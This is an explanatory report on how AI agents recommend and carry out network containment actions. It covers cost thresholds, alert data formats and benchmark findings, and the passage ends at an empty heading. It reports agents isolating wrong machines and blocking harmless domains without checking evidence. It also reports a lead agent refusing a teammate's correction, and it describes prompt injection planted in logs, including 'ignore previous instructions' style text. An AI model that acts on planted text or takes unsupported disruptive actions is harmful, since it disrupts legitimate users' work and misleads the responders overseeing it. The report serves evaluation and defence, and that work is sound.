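# Explaining and Verifying AI-Recommended Security Containment Actions

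## What is a containment action, and how does an AI system recommend one?

A containment action is a step that limits what an intruder can do inside a computer network. Examples include disconnecting a laptop, disabling an account, ending a user's open sessions and blocking traffic to an internet address. Security staff choose these steps themselves or automate them in advance. Vendors now also sell AI systems that investigate a suspected attack and then recommend or take a step. Most containment actions take something away from everyone who uses it. Disconnecting a laptop stops the intruder from using it but also makes it much less useful to its owner, so a mistaken action does real harm and even a correct one disrupts the owner's work.

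### From alert to incident

In a hypothetical case, an employee in a company's finance department types her password into a fake sign-in page. At 02:10 that night, someone uses the password to open a remote session on her laptop and runs a script there. Six minutes later, her account connects to the server that processes customers' payments, which she has permission to use but has never used at night.

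Her laptop runs an endpoint agent, a program that records activity on the machine and carries out commands from a central console. (An endpoint is a laptop, server or other device on the network.) The script resembles known attacks, so the agent raises an alert, an automatic notice that some activity may be malicious. The alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and starts the response. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour there: junior analysts sort incoming alerts, more experienced analysts investigate and escalate them, and specialists hunt for hidden intruders and examine the traces.

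An alert does not always mean an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guide to incident response. Its current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or security policy. If the employee was working late, the login and the script were events and the alert was false. Most alerts are false. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

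### Containment, eradication and recovery

Nelson and colleagues describe containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication removes malicious software, breached accounts, and the vulnerabilities that the attack exploited. Recovery restores normal operation, for example by rebuilding machines from clean backups, and confirms that the systems work. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), a general catalogue of security outcomes, likewise lists "Incidents are contained" and "Incidents are eradicated" as separate outcomes under Respond, and puts recovery under its own heading, Recover.

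For the finance employee's laptop, containment means cutting the intruder's connection tonight. Eradication means deleting the script and anything that would restart it. Recovery means giving her a new password and putting a clean machine back on the network.

Containment can overlap with eradication and recovery. Nelson and colleagues put disabling breached accounts under eradication and changing passwords under recovery, yet a responder who disables an account at 02:20 mainly wants to stop the intruder from getting further. The same command can serve both aims. Duration helps to tell them apart, and NIST suggests that organisations consider it when choosing a measure: an emergency workaround may last hours, a temporary one two weeks, and a permanent fix indefinitely. A containment action is usually short-lived and leaves most of the work still to do.

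### The common actions

Responders choose from a fairly small set of actions. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes how the company's endpoint security product, Defender for Endpoint, can isolate devices, restrict applications, and contain devices and users. Disabling accounts, revoking sessions and blocking addresses are common across security tools.

| Action | What it stops | What it disrupts | How easily it is undone |
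|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Remote control, data theft and spread from that device; the link to the security service stays open | All the user's network work; on a server that hosts virtual machines under Microsoft's Hyper-V, every one of those machines as well | One click, though devices behind web proxies may fail to reconnect |
| Isolate selectively | Most of the same traffic | Less: email and chat can stay open | One click |
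| Restrict applications | Programs without a Microsoft-issued signature | Legitimate software from other makers | One click |
| Contain an unmanaged device | Traffic between that device and protected machines | Whatever relies on the device; containing a router can break connectivity for others | One click |
| Contain a user | Network logons, file sharing and remote desktop on protected machines | The employee's remote work on those machines | Expires within five days, or an administrator lifts it |
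| Disable an account | New sign-ins wherever the organisation's directory controls access | All the employee's work; for an account that software uses, the service itself | Re-enabling is quick, but failed jobs may need repair |
| Revoke sessions | Renewal of existing sign-ins | The user must sign in again | Nothing to undo |
| Block a domain or address | Connections to the intruder's server | Legitimate services at the same address | Removing the rule |

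An action that is easy to reverse can still have lasting consequences. A responder can reconnect the payment server with a click, but that doesn't complete the payments that failed in the meantime. Trend Micro, another security vendor, warns that some response actions on critical endpoints could obstruct key operations, and recommends exempting such machines from those actions. For certain critical machines, such as the domain controllers that manage logins for a whole network, Microsoft's software blocks only specific ports and directions of traffic, so that the machine keeps working.

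### Playbooks and language-model agents

Until recently, automatic containment nearly always meant a playbook, a fixed list of steps for a given kind of threat. People can follow a playbook from a document, or software can run it. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), announced a tool for building playbooks by hand. The tool combines a database of individual countermeasures, matched to intruders' techniques, with a web application that assembles them into a plan.

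An automated playbook can be very short. Palo Alto Networks documents one that isolates a machine through Microsoft's product. It takes a device ID, hostname or IP address, and a choice between full isolation (the default) and selective isolation. Its components include a check that the connection to Microsoft's product is available, a check for errors and the isolation command. None of these components evaluates whether isolation is a good idea. That decision comes from the rule or person that started the playbook.

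Suppose the company in the invented case has a rule that isolates any workstation with a high-severity script alert. The rule cuts off the laptop, but it doesn't affect the payment server unless the rule's author foresaw that an account might move from one machine to the other and wrote a branch for it.

A language-model agent works differently. It is software that lets a large language model, an AI system that produces text, use tools in a loop. The software gives the model the alert and a list of searches it may run. The model requests a search, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next search. For the 02:10 alert, the searches might cover where the sign-in came from, what the script did, and which other machines the account has touched since. The search for other machines finds the payment server. The agent then gives a verdict and proposes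 an action based on its findings, perhaps disabling the account, isolating the laptop, and ending the account's session on the payment server while leaving the server online.

An agent can follow a path that nobody had to foresee, but this also means that nobody reviewed the path in advance. An engineer can read a playbook line by line and test every branch before an attack, whereas an agent's route depends on the evidence and on how the model interprets it, and a misreading at one step carries through to the recommendation. Nelson and colleagues' advice is not specific to any technology and applies to both designs. They suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions and recommend that incident handlers keep the ability to choose actions manually.

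### What vendors sell in 2026

On 3 August 2026 SentinelOne, an American security company, announced that its Purple AI system and its automation software could together investigate alerts, reach verdicts and execute responses. Customers decide where the system acts alone and where it waits for human approval. SentinelOne dismissed older playbooks as decision trees that fail when events don't follow the script. The criticism has some merit, but SentinelOne sells the alternative. In an earlier release, on 17 June 2026, SentinelOne described a system that collects evidence, builds a timeline of the attack and gives a verdict, using Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and SentinelOne's own models. The verdict can trigger a response under the customer's policy or prompt an analyst with recommended actions.

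SentinelOne reported in August that the system was handling more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, that more than a third of eligible customers were running it, and that it investigated nearly three times as many alerts as analysts did by hand. These figures measure activity, and the announcement gave no figures for how often the verdicts were correct or the responses worked. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* repeated the announcement almost word for word, so it offers no independent check. The new workflow features were not yet in general release, which SentinelOne expected later that quarter.

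These features still rely on prewritten steps. A language model reasons over the findings and then calls "validated response snippets", blocks of action that the customer's team builds once and reuses. Microsoft's automatic isolation also separates the decision from the prewritten steps. In an undated post, Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which its software correlated two detections, selected isolation and then started a set playbook to carry it out. By the post's timestamps, 102 of the 128 seconds this took passed between detection and decision, and the isolation playbook took 12. Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations, sets a time limit on it and lets staff release the device. The company claims 99% precision for the verdicts behind it, meaning that about one in a hundred would be wrong. Microsoft also chose to publicise the QNET case.

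### How a recommendation can fail

A recommendation can go wrong in several quite separate ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An AI system can recommend containing the wrong target. In the simplest case, the alert is a false alarm, and a finance employee who was only working late loses access to her account. In other cases the attack is real, but the system names the wrong computer. This can happen when a payment server's log records the intruder's IP address. Networks reassign addresses, so the system may name the computer that held that address yesterday. Microsoft's console warns the responder when another device is using the address of the device about to be contained.

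A containment action can also target the right system but cause too much disruption. Isolating the payment server would cut off the intruder, but it would also stop the company from taking payments. To decide whether isolation is worthwhile, a responder has to assess separately how likely it is that the intruder exists and how much harm the intruder could do there.

Containment can also come too late. A responder who approves the laptop's isolation at 02:30 is fourteen minutes too late to keep the intruder off the payment server. Investigators may delay containment deliberately so they can watch an intruder and gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues caution that the intruder can use that time to gain further access or compromise other systems. There can also be technical delays after a responder acts. When a responder contains an unmanaged device, Microsoft allows up to five minutes for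 the details to reach the machines that must block it.

A command can fail even when the recommendation is sound. If the laptop is offline, Microsoft's service keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, after which an administrator has to issue the command again. This failure is fairly easy to notice because the console shows whether each action succeeded.

The hardest failure to notice is a command that succeeds while the intruder keeps access. Sign-in tokens often cause this. When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity service issues an access token, which opens an application such as email, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. Revoking a user's sessions cancels the refresh token. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) states that access tokens for Microsoft 365 cannot be revoked and expire after one hour by default. So an intruder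 who opened the employee's email at 02:15 could keep reading it until 03:15, even though a responder revoked her sessions at 02:20 and saw the command succeed. Microsoft has narrowed this gap for applications that support continuous access evaluation, which lets the identity service make an application reject a user's tokens before they expire. Even then, Microsoft allows for a delay of up to 15 minutes.

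An intruder can also keep access because the action covered too little. Microsoft's "contain user" action works on protected machines and leaves the account enabled in the identity service, so a cloud application may still accept the stolen password. Isolating the laptop does not end a session that the intruder has since opened on the payment server from somewhere else. Microsoft writes that isolating only the device or only the user leaves gaps. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that searches superficially for other affected machines may let the incident continue on them indefinitely, without the organisation's knowledge.

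### From recommendation to verification

A containment decision involving both an AI system and a person has five steps: recommend, explain, approve, execute and verify. For example, at 02:18 the agent recommends disabling the finance employee's account and isolating her laptop. It explains why, citing the unfamiliar sign-in, the script and the connection to the payment server. A responder approves, changes or rejects the proposal, unless the organisation has authorised that kind of action in advance. Software then executes the commands. The final step is to verify the postcondition, which is the state the action was meant to bring about in the network. In this case, the account should have no live session on the laptop, the payment server or the company's email, and a fresh attempt to sign in with the stolen password should fail.

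A responder who has to approve an action can catch a wrong target or an excessive disruption if the explanation gives enough detail to recognise it, but the review gives the intruder a few more minutes to act. Approval at 02:18 also comes too early to show that the email session will survive, because nobody has yet run the command that will fail to end it.

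## Why must severity and confidence be stated separately?

Severity is how much harm a suspected attack would do if it is real and nobody stops it. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to a claim, such as that an attack is under way. Either can be high while the other is low. *Optional top-level ASFF attributes*, a page documenting Amazon Web Services' alert format, gives the example of a data theft alert based only on an unusual pattern of network traffic. Data theft is serious, but confidence is low because nobody has verified that any data left.

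### Equal scores, different actions

A security product can also combine the two quantities into a single risk score, such as probability multiplied by loss. Suppose a responder receives two alerts that each score $9,000. (All figures in these examples are hypothetical.) One is for a 90% chance that a laptop is running a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency, which would cost the company $10,000 if nobody removed it. The other is for a 0.9% chance that an intruder controls the payment server, which would cost $1,000,000.

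The responder should isolate the laptop, which costs perhaps $500 in lost work, but keep the payment server online while someone looks for more evidence. Isolating the server would cost $200,000 in lost sales to avoid an expected loss of only $9,000.

The difference here comes from the disruption cost, the harm that a containment action itself does to legitimate work. If the company's single score were an expected loss in dollars, comparing it with the disruption cost would be enough to choose between containing and doing nothing. To decide whether to investigate first, the responder also needs the probability itself. The laptop alert is already 90% certain, so a closer look will rarely change the decision, whereas a closer look at the server could easily change it.

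### Three kinds of confidence

A figure such as "90% confident" is incomplete without the claim it applies to. A containment recommendation depends on three claims: the activity is malicious, the target is correct, and the action will stop the attack.

Suppose an AI agent is 90% sure that the activity on the finance employee's account at 02:10 is an attack. It recommends isolating the payment server only because an old log links that server to the intruder's IP address. If the attack is real, there is a 25% chance that the intruder is on that server. The probability that the server has an intruder on it is then 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%. A responder who sees only the 90% will overestimate this probability fourfold.

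The agent can also be right about the attack and the account but wrong about the remedy. For example, revoking the employee's sessions doesn't cancel her access tokens, so confidence that revocation will end the intruder's access immediately should be low, even if the agent is certain about the attack.

Each doubt calls for a different step. If the responder doubts that the activity is malicious, she can phone to ask whether the employee was working. If she doubts the target, she can look up which machine held the address at the time. If she doubts the action, she can choose another or add a second one. She cannot tell from one overall percentage which of these steps to take.

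### The containment threshold

A simple comparison of expected costs gives a rule for when to contain. It uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the attack is real and involves this target.
- L is the loss if the attack continues.
- e is the share of that loss that the action prevents on average, allowing for the chance that it fails.
- D is the disruption cost.

If the responder does nothing, the expected cost is p·L. If she contains the target, the organisation pays D whether or not there is an attack, and it still bears the part of the loss that the action fails to prevent, which is p·(1 − e)·L on average. Containment is cheaper when

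D + p·(1 − e)·L < p·L

which simplifies to

p·e·L > D

Dividing by e·L gives the containment threshold:

p > D / (e·L)

The right-hand side does not contain p, so an organisation can estimate the threshold for a given machine, action and type of attack in advance, then compare it with the system's confidence when an alert arrives. The comparison assumes that claims made at 25% confidence turn out true about a quarter of the time, which may not be true of an AI system.

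Suppose isolation prevents 80% of the loss, so e = 0.8. For the finance employee's laptop, if D is $500 and L is $50,000, the threshold is 500 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 1.25%. For the payment server, if D is $200,000 and L is $1,000,000, it is 200,000 / (0.8 × 1,000,000), or 25%.

The laptop's threshold of 1.25% is the break-even point, though it may look recklessly low. At that probability, only one isolation in 80 stops a real intruder, and the other 79 are wrongful containments, meaning actions against legitimate machines, accounts or services. The 80 isolations cost $40,000 in total, and the one that stops an intruder prevents a $40,000 loss. Above 1.25%, the company comes out ahead on average, although its staff may lose patience with security at a much lower rate of wrongful containment.

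The threshold also depends heavily on how well the action works. If isolating the payment server would prevent only 20% of the loss, perhaps because the intruder has already copied most of the data, the threshold rises to 100%, and even certainty that the attack is real would not justify isolation.

The rule compares one action with doing nothing, but a responder usually has several actions to choose from and should prefer the one with the largest net benefit, p·e·L − D. Ending the suspicious session on the payment server might prevent only half the loss but cost $1,000. At p = 0.6, the expected net benefit is $280,000 for isolating the server and $299,000 for ending the session. Isolation is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 25%, but it is better than ending the session only once p exceeds about 66%.

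Some systems authorise action on confidence alone, so they in effect apply the same threshold to every target. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and collects evidence such as the addresses the malware contacts. An item becomes eligible for automatic enforcement, such as blocking, when at least one source outside the sandbox also reports it. Analysts review some of the remaining items, and the system keeps the rest as background.

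In a test on 35 malware samples, 48 of 489 items were eligible, but 34 of those qualified because their file fingerprints appeared in the public collection that had supplied the samples. Only 14 had independent support. The rule also does not account for what a block would disrupt. An address that hosts both malware and a supplier's website needs the same single confirmation as an address that only malware uses. Kekatos and colleagues did not connect the system to tools that carry out blocks, so they could not measure how much disruption the rule would cause.

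### What a review is worth

A responder can use the same quantities to decide whether to check a recommendation before acting on it. Suppose that p is 0.6 for both machines and that a review takes 30 minutes. The reviewer catches 80% of wrongful containments and never rejects a correct one. Losses on the payment server grow by $100,000 an hour, so a real attack does another $50,000 of damage during the review, 80% of which immediate isolation would have prevented. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $24,000. There is a 40% chance that isolation is wrong and an 80% chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, which would avoid $200,000 in disruption. The expected saving is 0.4 × 0.8 × $200,000, or $64,000, which exceeds the cost of waiting, so the responder should wait for the review.

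The same calculation for the laptop, with losses growing by $10,000 an hour, gives the opposite answer.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack continues (L) | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Disruption cost (D) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Containment threshold | 1.25% | 25% |
| Expected cost of a 30-minute wait | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| Expected saving from the review | $160 | $64,000 |
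| Better choice at p = 0.6 | Isolate now | Review first |
| Longest review worth waiting for | 2 minutes | 80 minutes |

The responder should wait to isolate the payment server, even though it is a more valuable target than the laptop and loses money ten times faster. Disrupting the server costs 400 times as much as disrupting the laptop, so avoiding a mistake is worth much more. The responder can still end the suspicious session immediately while the review continues.

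A review becomes less valuable as confidence rises. At p = 0.9, the expected saving on the server falls to $16,000, because the recommendation is rarely wrong, and the cost of waiting rises to $36,000, so the responder should isolate the server immediately. The saving and the cost are equal at p = 0.8.

A review can also be worthwhile below the 25% threshold. At p = 0.1, isolating the server immediately would lose $120,000 on average. Reviewing first and isolating only if the reviewer agrees would gain $20,000, because the reviewer rejects most of the false alarms and approves isolation for the real attacks. If the reviewer's time is free, this remains better than doing nothing down to a probability of about 7%. The sensible response for this server is therefore to leave it alone below 7%, review between 7% and 80%, and isolate immediately above 80%. Turning such figures into approval rules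 is a separate matter, since a reviewer has many alerts to deal with at once.

### What the model leaves out

The most consequential simplification is the assumption that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. Real reviewers sometimes do, and each such mistake lets an attack continue. In the server example at p = 0.6, waiting for review is better by $40,000 on average. A reviewer who wrongly rejected containment in 12% of real attacks would eliminate that advantage. The case for human review therefore depends on how often reviewers reject correct recommendations as well as how often they catch false alarms.

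Containment can also prevent investigators from gathering evidence by watching the intruder. That loss belongs in D, though few organisations could put a monetary value on it. Waiting can also lead to lost evidence, because the intruder can use the time to delete logs.

The model also assumes that the attack continues at a steady rate until someone stops it. A human intruder may notice that one machine has gone offline and immediately start encrypting the others. Isolating a single laptop might then prevent much less than 80% of the loss, or even increase it. This is a reason to contain all the affected machines and accounts together, and it makes e hard to estimate for any one action.

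The costs are also uncertain, which matters more for some decisions than for others. If the loss from the laptop were a tenth of the estimate, the threshold would rise from 1.25% to 12.5%, and at p = 0.6 the responder should still isolate it. But if the loss from the payment server could be anything from $300,000 to $3,000,000, the threshold could be anything from 83% to 8%, and the responder can't tell whether 60% confidence justifies disconnecting it. An organisation should therefore focus on estimating costs for the few systems that are expensive to disconnect.

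The expected cost of a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 is the same as that of a certain loss of $10,000. A company that a $1,000,000 loss would bankrupt should contain a suspected threat at a lower probability than the expected-cost formula gives.

### What existing data formats record

Software can apply the threshold only if it has access to the quantities involved. Security products exchange much of that information in standard formats.

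STIX is a format for sharing threat information between organisations. Its current specification is *STIX v2.1* (2025), from the industry standards body OASIS. OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024) is a draft addition for describing incidents. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives alerts from different vendors a common structure, and Tenzir's *Detection Finding* lists the fields OCSF uses for alerts. AWS has its own format for alerts in its cloud and publishes the full list of fields.

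| Format | Harm from the attack | Confidence | Disruption cost of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX 2.1, properties common to all objects | No field | 0–100, optional | No field |
| Draft STIX incident extension | Effects on availability, data, money and other things | 0–100, optional | Only harm that has already happened |
| OCSF alert | Impact, optional | Low, medium or high, with an optional score | No field |
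| AWS alert | Severity label, with optional criticality from 0 to 100 | 0–100, optional | No field |

"Severity" doesn't always mean the harm that an attack would do. In OCSF it measures the effort and expense of resolving the incident, and the separate "impact" field is closer to L. AWS's *Required top-level ASFF attributes* bases severity mostly on how far the attack has progressed. "Medium" means an active compromise with no sign that the intruder has achieved their aims, while "high" and "critical" mean that they have. Always containing the highest severity first could therefore be a mistake, because containment may prevent more harm in a medium case than in a critical one, where the data may already be gone.

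AWS deliberately leaves the importance of the affected machine out of severity and records it as criticality. This is useful, but criticality affects both sides of the containment rule. A payment server is critical because both losing control of it and disconnecting it would be expensive. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) faces the same difficulty because it proposes adjusting an AI system's autonomy partly to the criticality of business operations. A high criticality score is a good reason to look carefully, but the responder can't use it alone to decide whether to isolate the machine.

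The confidence fields in OCSF and AWS mostly concern whether the activity is malicious. OCSF defines confidence as the accuracy of the rule that raised the alert, so it reflects the rule's general record more than the evidence in a particular case. AWS defines it as the likelihood that the alert correctly identifies the behaviour it was meant to find. Neither format has a separate field for confidence that the target is right or that a proposed action will work.

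Older definitions sometimes mixed confidence with severity. Query's *Detection Finding*, a vendor's schema based on OCSF, includes a deprecated field for confidence "of the reported event severity". This value could be high for an attack that was certainly minor. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings* now exports the two as separate fields. Software that connects products can also mix the two. In the deployment that Kekatos and colleagues worked with, one connector multiplied a vulnerability's score on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, by ten and used the result as confidence. A doubtful report of a very severe flaw would then look almost certain. Their new model uses such scores only to help rank sources.

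Even a sound confidence figure can become less useful when a product converts it into words. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* describes a threat intelligence product that translates STIX confidence from 1 to 29 into "Low", 30 to 69 into "Medium" and 70 to 100 into "High". The thresholds for the laptop (1.25%) and the payment server (25%) both fall in "Low". A responder who sees only that word cannot tell whether to isolate neither machine, the laptop alone or both.

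Disruption cost is the quantity most often missing. OCSF and AWS alerts both have a standard field for recommended remediation, but neither has one for the disruption it would cause. *STIX 2.1 COA Playbook Extension* comes closer. It gives each response playbook an impact score from 1 to 100, separate from the severity of the conditions the playbook addresses. A playbook that only investigates might score 1, and one that changes firewall rules should score higher. But the score is set per playbook, so an isolation playbook would have the same score for a laptop and a payment server. The score also has no unit, so nobody can compare it directly with a loss in dollars.

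The draft incident extension can link a response task to an outage that the task caused and give the monetary loss as a range. An organisation that kept such records could use past isolations to estimate the disruption cost of the next one. It would still have to store the estimate where its software can read it before acting. In AWS's format, that could be one of the 50 user-defined entries allowed in each alert.

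## How often are AI containment decisions wrong, and does confidence reveal it?

A containment threshold only helps if the system's confidence is accurate, so a responder needs to know how often AI systems contain the wrong target and whether their confidence is lower in those cases. Researchers have measured error rates in simulations but have tested confidence much less.

### A test that scores actions

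*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) provides the most direct test, a simulated incident in which a language-model agent can both investigate and contain an attack. A second language model plays the intruder, who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, opens data there and tries to send it out. The software restricts the intruder to moves that fit this sequence. The agent has 15 steps, and at each one it can search the logs, read an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report. The attack keeps advancing unless the agent contains it.

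For containment, Barnes scored only the commands that an agent executed, not written recommendations to isolate a machine. Many other tests ask a model to classify alerts or answer questions about logs, but a model that does well on those can still isolate the wrong server.

Each model played 40 episodes. The "false positive rate," as Barnes calls it, ranged from 45% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with two other models in between. An earlier draft of the paper gave higher figures for the same four models. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), an online leaderboard for the test, added two models in February 2026, which raised the top of the range to 97.5%. It added two more later that month, for a total of eight, and the range did not change.

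| Model | Episodes with any containment (of 40) | Episodes with a wrongful containment (of 40) | Wrongful share of the episodes with containment | Average step of first containment | Actions preceded by trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% | 7.8 | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% | 9.8 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
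| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% | 4.3 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 | 39.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 10.6 | 26.7% |

The false positive rate is the share of episodes in which the agent took at least one wrongful containment action. For example, an agent that isolates the right laptop but also blocks one harmless domain has a false positive in that episode. The share of actions that were wrongful is much lower. For the first four models, Barnes reports 0.42 to 0.44 wrongful actions for each correct one. If that ratio holds across all their actions, about 30% were wrongful.

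The models usually found the real threat. According to Barnes, all four identified it whenever they acted, but they also acted on other targets. The published traces suggest that GPT-5.2 tended to isolate the machine an intruder would typically move to next and to block harmless domains whose names suggested billing or human resources, often without first searching the logs for those domains.

Low false positive rates also partly reflect inaction. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 shares the lowest rate, but it took containment action in only 21 episodes, and 18 of those included a wrongful action, slightly worse than GPT-5.2's 33 out of 40. GPT-5.2 Codex was the most accurate of the eight models by this measure, and it usually acted by the fifth step.

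With 40 episodes per model, small differences between models could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45%, and about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2's 82.5%. These two models probably differ, but Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash may not. The paper also gives the number of standard-difficulty scenarios as 20 in one sentence and 40 in the next. If there were only 20, some episodes repeated a scenario, and the uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

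Every episode also contained an attack, so the test measures whether an agent picks the right targets during a real incident, not whether it would leave the finance employee alone if she were only working late. Nearly all alerts in a real SOC come from harmless activity like that. Barnes noticed during development that agents were less likely to contain anything when the artificial evidence lacked realistic details about its origin, so the rates depend partly on how the simulation presents evidence.

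### Evidence before action, and no action at all

An agent can pick the right target for a bad reason. To detect this, Barnes measured the evidence-gated action rate, the share of containment actions an agent takes only after fetching trusted evidence about the target. If an agent isolates a laptop without first fetching a trusted record that mentions it, the action doesn't count towards the rate, even if the intruder was on that laptop.

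The share of containment actions taken after the agent had fetched relevant evidence ranged from 26.7% for Kimi K2.5 to 72.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For five of the eight models, most containment actions came before any such check. Higher rates did not go with fewer mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checked most often, still took a wrongful action in 37 of 40 episodes. An agent may fetch relevant evidence and still misread it. A responder can therefore use this measure to reject actions that have no evidence behind them, but still has to judge whether the evidence supports the others.

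Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite failure. In 15 of its 40 episodes, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report without containing anything. In all 15, the intruder reached the final stage, sending data out.

The test's overall score does not penalise an agent for letting the attack run. An agent gains a point for each correct containment action and loses half a point for each wrongful one, up to a maximum loss of one point per type of action. After that, further mistakes of the same type do not lower its score. GPT-5.2 scored 3.07 overall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.37, although GPT-5.2 took wrongful actions in nearly twice as many episodes. Barnes warns against using this score alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

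Training on such a score may not make a model more restrained either. Barnes trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the four parts of the score. After training, the model contained something in 75% of episodes and took a wrongful action in 70%. The experiment was preliminary, but these results are no better than those of several larger models without special training.

### Text planted in the evidence

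Intruders can also influence an agent's choice of target. A language model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish between them. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in something the model will read, such as an email or a log entry. In the finance employee's case, an intruder might leave a fake notice that names the payment server as the source of the infection. If the agent acted on the notice and isolated the server, it would stop the company's payments, as the intruder intended.

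Agents can't avoid planted text by refusing to read suspicious material, because their job is to investigate it. Barnes put planted text in every scenario and counted a violation when an agent ran a command containing a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in that text. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions produced violation rates of 0% to 7% among the first four models. Text that imitated ordinary security material worked in 15% to 25% of cases. Of the four models tested later, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate for this kind of text, at 45%.

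These rates can both overcount and undercount violations. If an agent searched the logs for a planted domain to check whether it was real, that harmless search would count as a violation. Isolating the wrong machine because of a planted story would not count if the agent repeated none of the story's unique details.

### Newer models and written plans

Newer models have since replaced all eight. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including the more recent Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it assessed only their written reports and plans and did not have them carry out containment. For each of ten compromised cloud servers, the models received a copy of the disk, alerts and scan results, and had to reconstruct the attack and plan the repair. Three other language models graded the answers against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

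Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with an average of 72.4% across finding the problems and planning the response. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning the response, and GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, at 34.7 percentage points. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone. On average, they detected 58.8% of the persistence mechanisms the graders looked for, such as a scheduled task that restarts the intruder's program, compared with 75.4% of the more visible signs of intrusion.

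These errors are mostly omissions. A missed persistence mechanism lets the intruder return after the responder believes the incident is over. The grading rewards complete answers, so it doesn't measure whether the newer models still contain more than they should. Wang and colleagues confirm that planning lags behind detection, but OpenSec's finding about wrongful containment remains untested on these models.

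A team of agents can keep the wrong containment target even after one of them has found the mistake. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent contained one network gateway while an analyst agent held a log showing that the attack came from another. The analyst named the right machine and explained why the lead's evidence reflected only routine activity. The lead replied that it couldn't authorise a change of target, and the error stayed in the final record. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

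### A more favourable result

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures for recommended actions. Raw logs are far too long to give to a model, so the system first runs a fixed set of searches for signs of attack and summarises the matches. It then retrieves the summaries most relevant to a question and gives only those to the model.

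The researchers applied this to an exercise in which one team attacked a Windows network and another defended it. They split the attack into three periods of five or six minutes and asked what the attacker had done and what defences to use. They then compared the recommendations with what the human defenders did in the same period, such as revoking a fraudulent certificate or restarting the server that manages logins. On average, Claude Sonnet 4's recommendations covered 89% of the defenders' actions (recall), and 76% of its recommendations matched something the defenders did (precision).

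| Window | Recommendations | Matched the defenders | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 60% | 100% |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |

This result looks far better than OpenSec's false positive rates of 45% to 97.5%, mostly because the two teams count errors differently. At least one recommendation did not match in two of the three windows, which is a false positive rate of 67% by OpenSec's method. OpenSec's estimate of about 30% wrongful actions corresponds to a precision of about 70%, close to the 76% here. With only three windows, the agreement could be a coincidence.

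The defenders took all three of Claude Sonnet 4's unmatched actions in other windows, so a mismatch in this study was also not necessarily a mistake. In the first window the model recommended disabling a user and resetting a password, which the defenders did in the second. In the third it recommended revoking a certificate, which they had done in the first. However, Cadet and colleagues counted isolating the login server as equivalent to restarting it, although the two disrupt the network differently. The match shows that the model's choices were similar to this team's. Nobody carried out its recommendations, so there is no evidence of whether they would have worked.

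The study does show how much a recommendation depends on the evidence the model receives. In a separate test on 17 malware cases, Cadet and colleagues scored models on questions such as which machine was infected. Claude Sonnet 4 found 39% of the correct answers with one summary per question and 94% with seven. In one case, a search that returned only the ten most frequent matches dropped an eleventh address belonging to the attacker, so the model never saw that address and couldn't express doubt about it.

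### How to measure calibration

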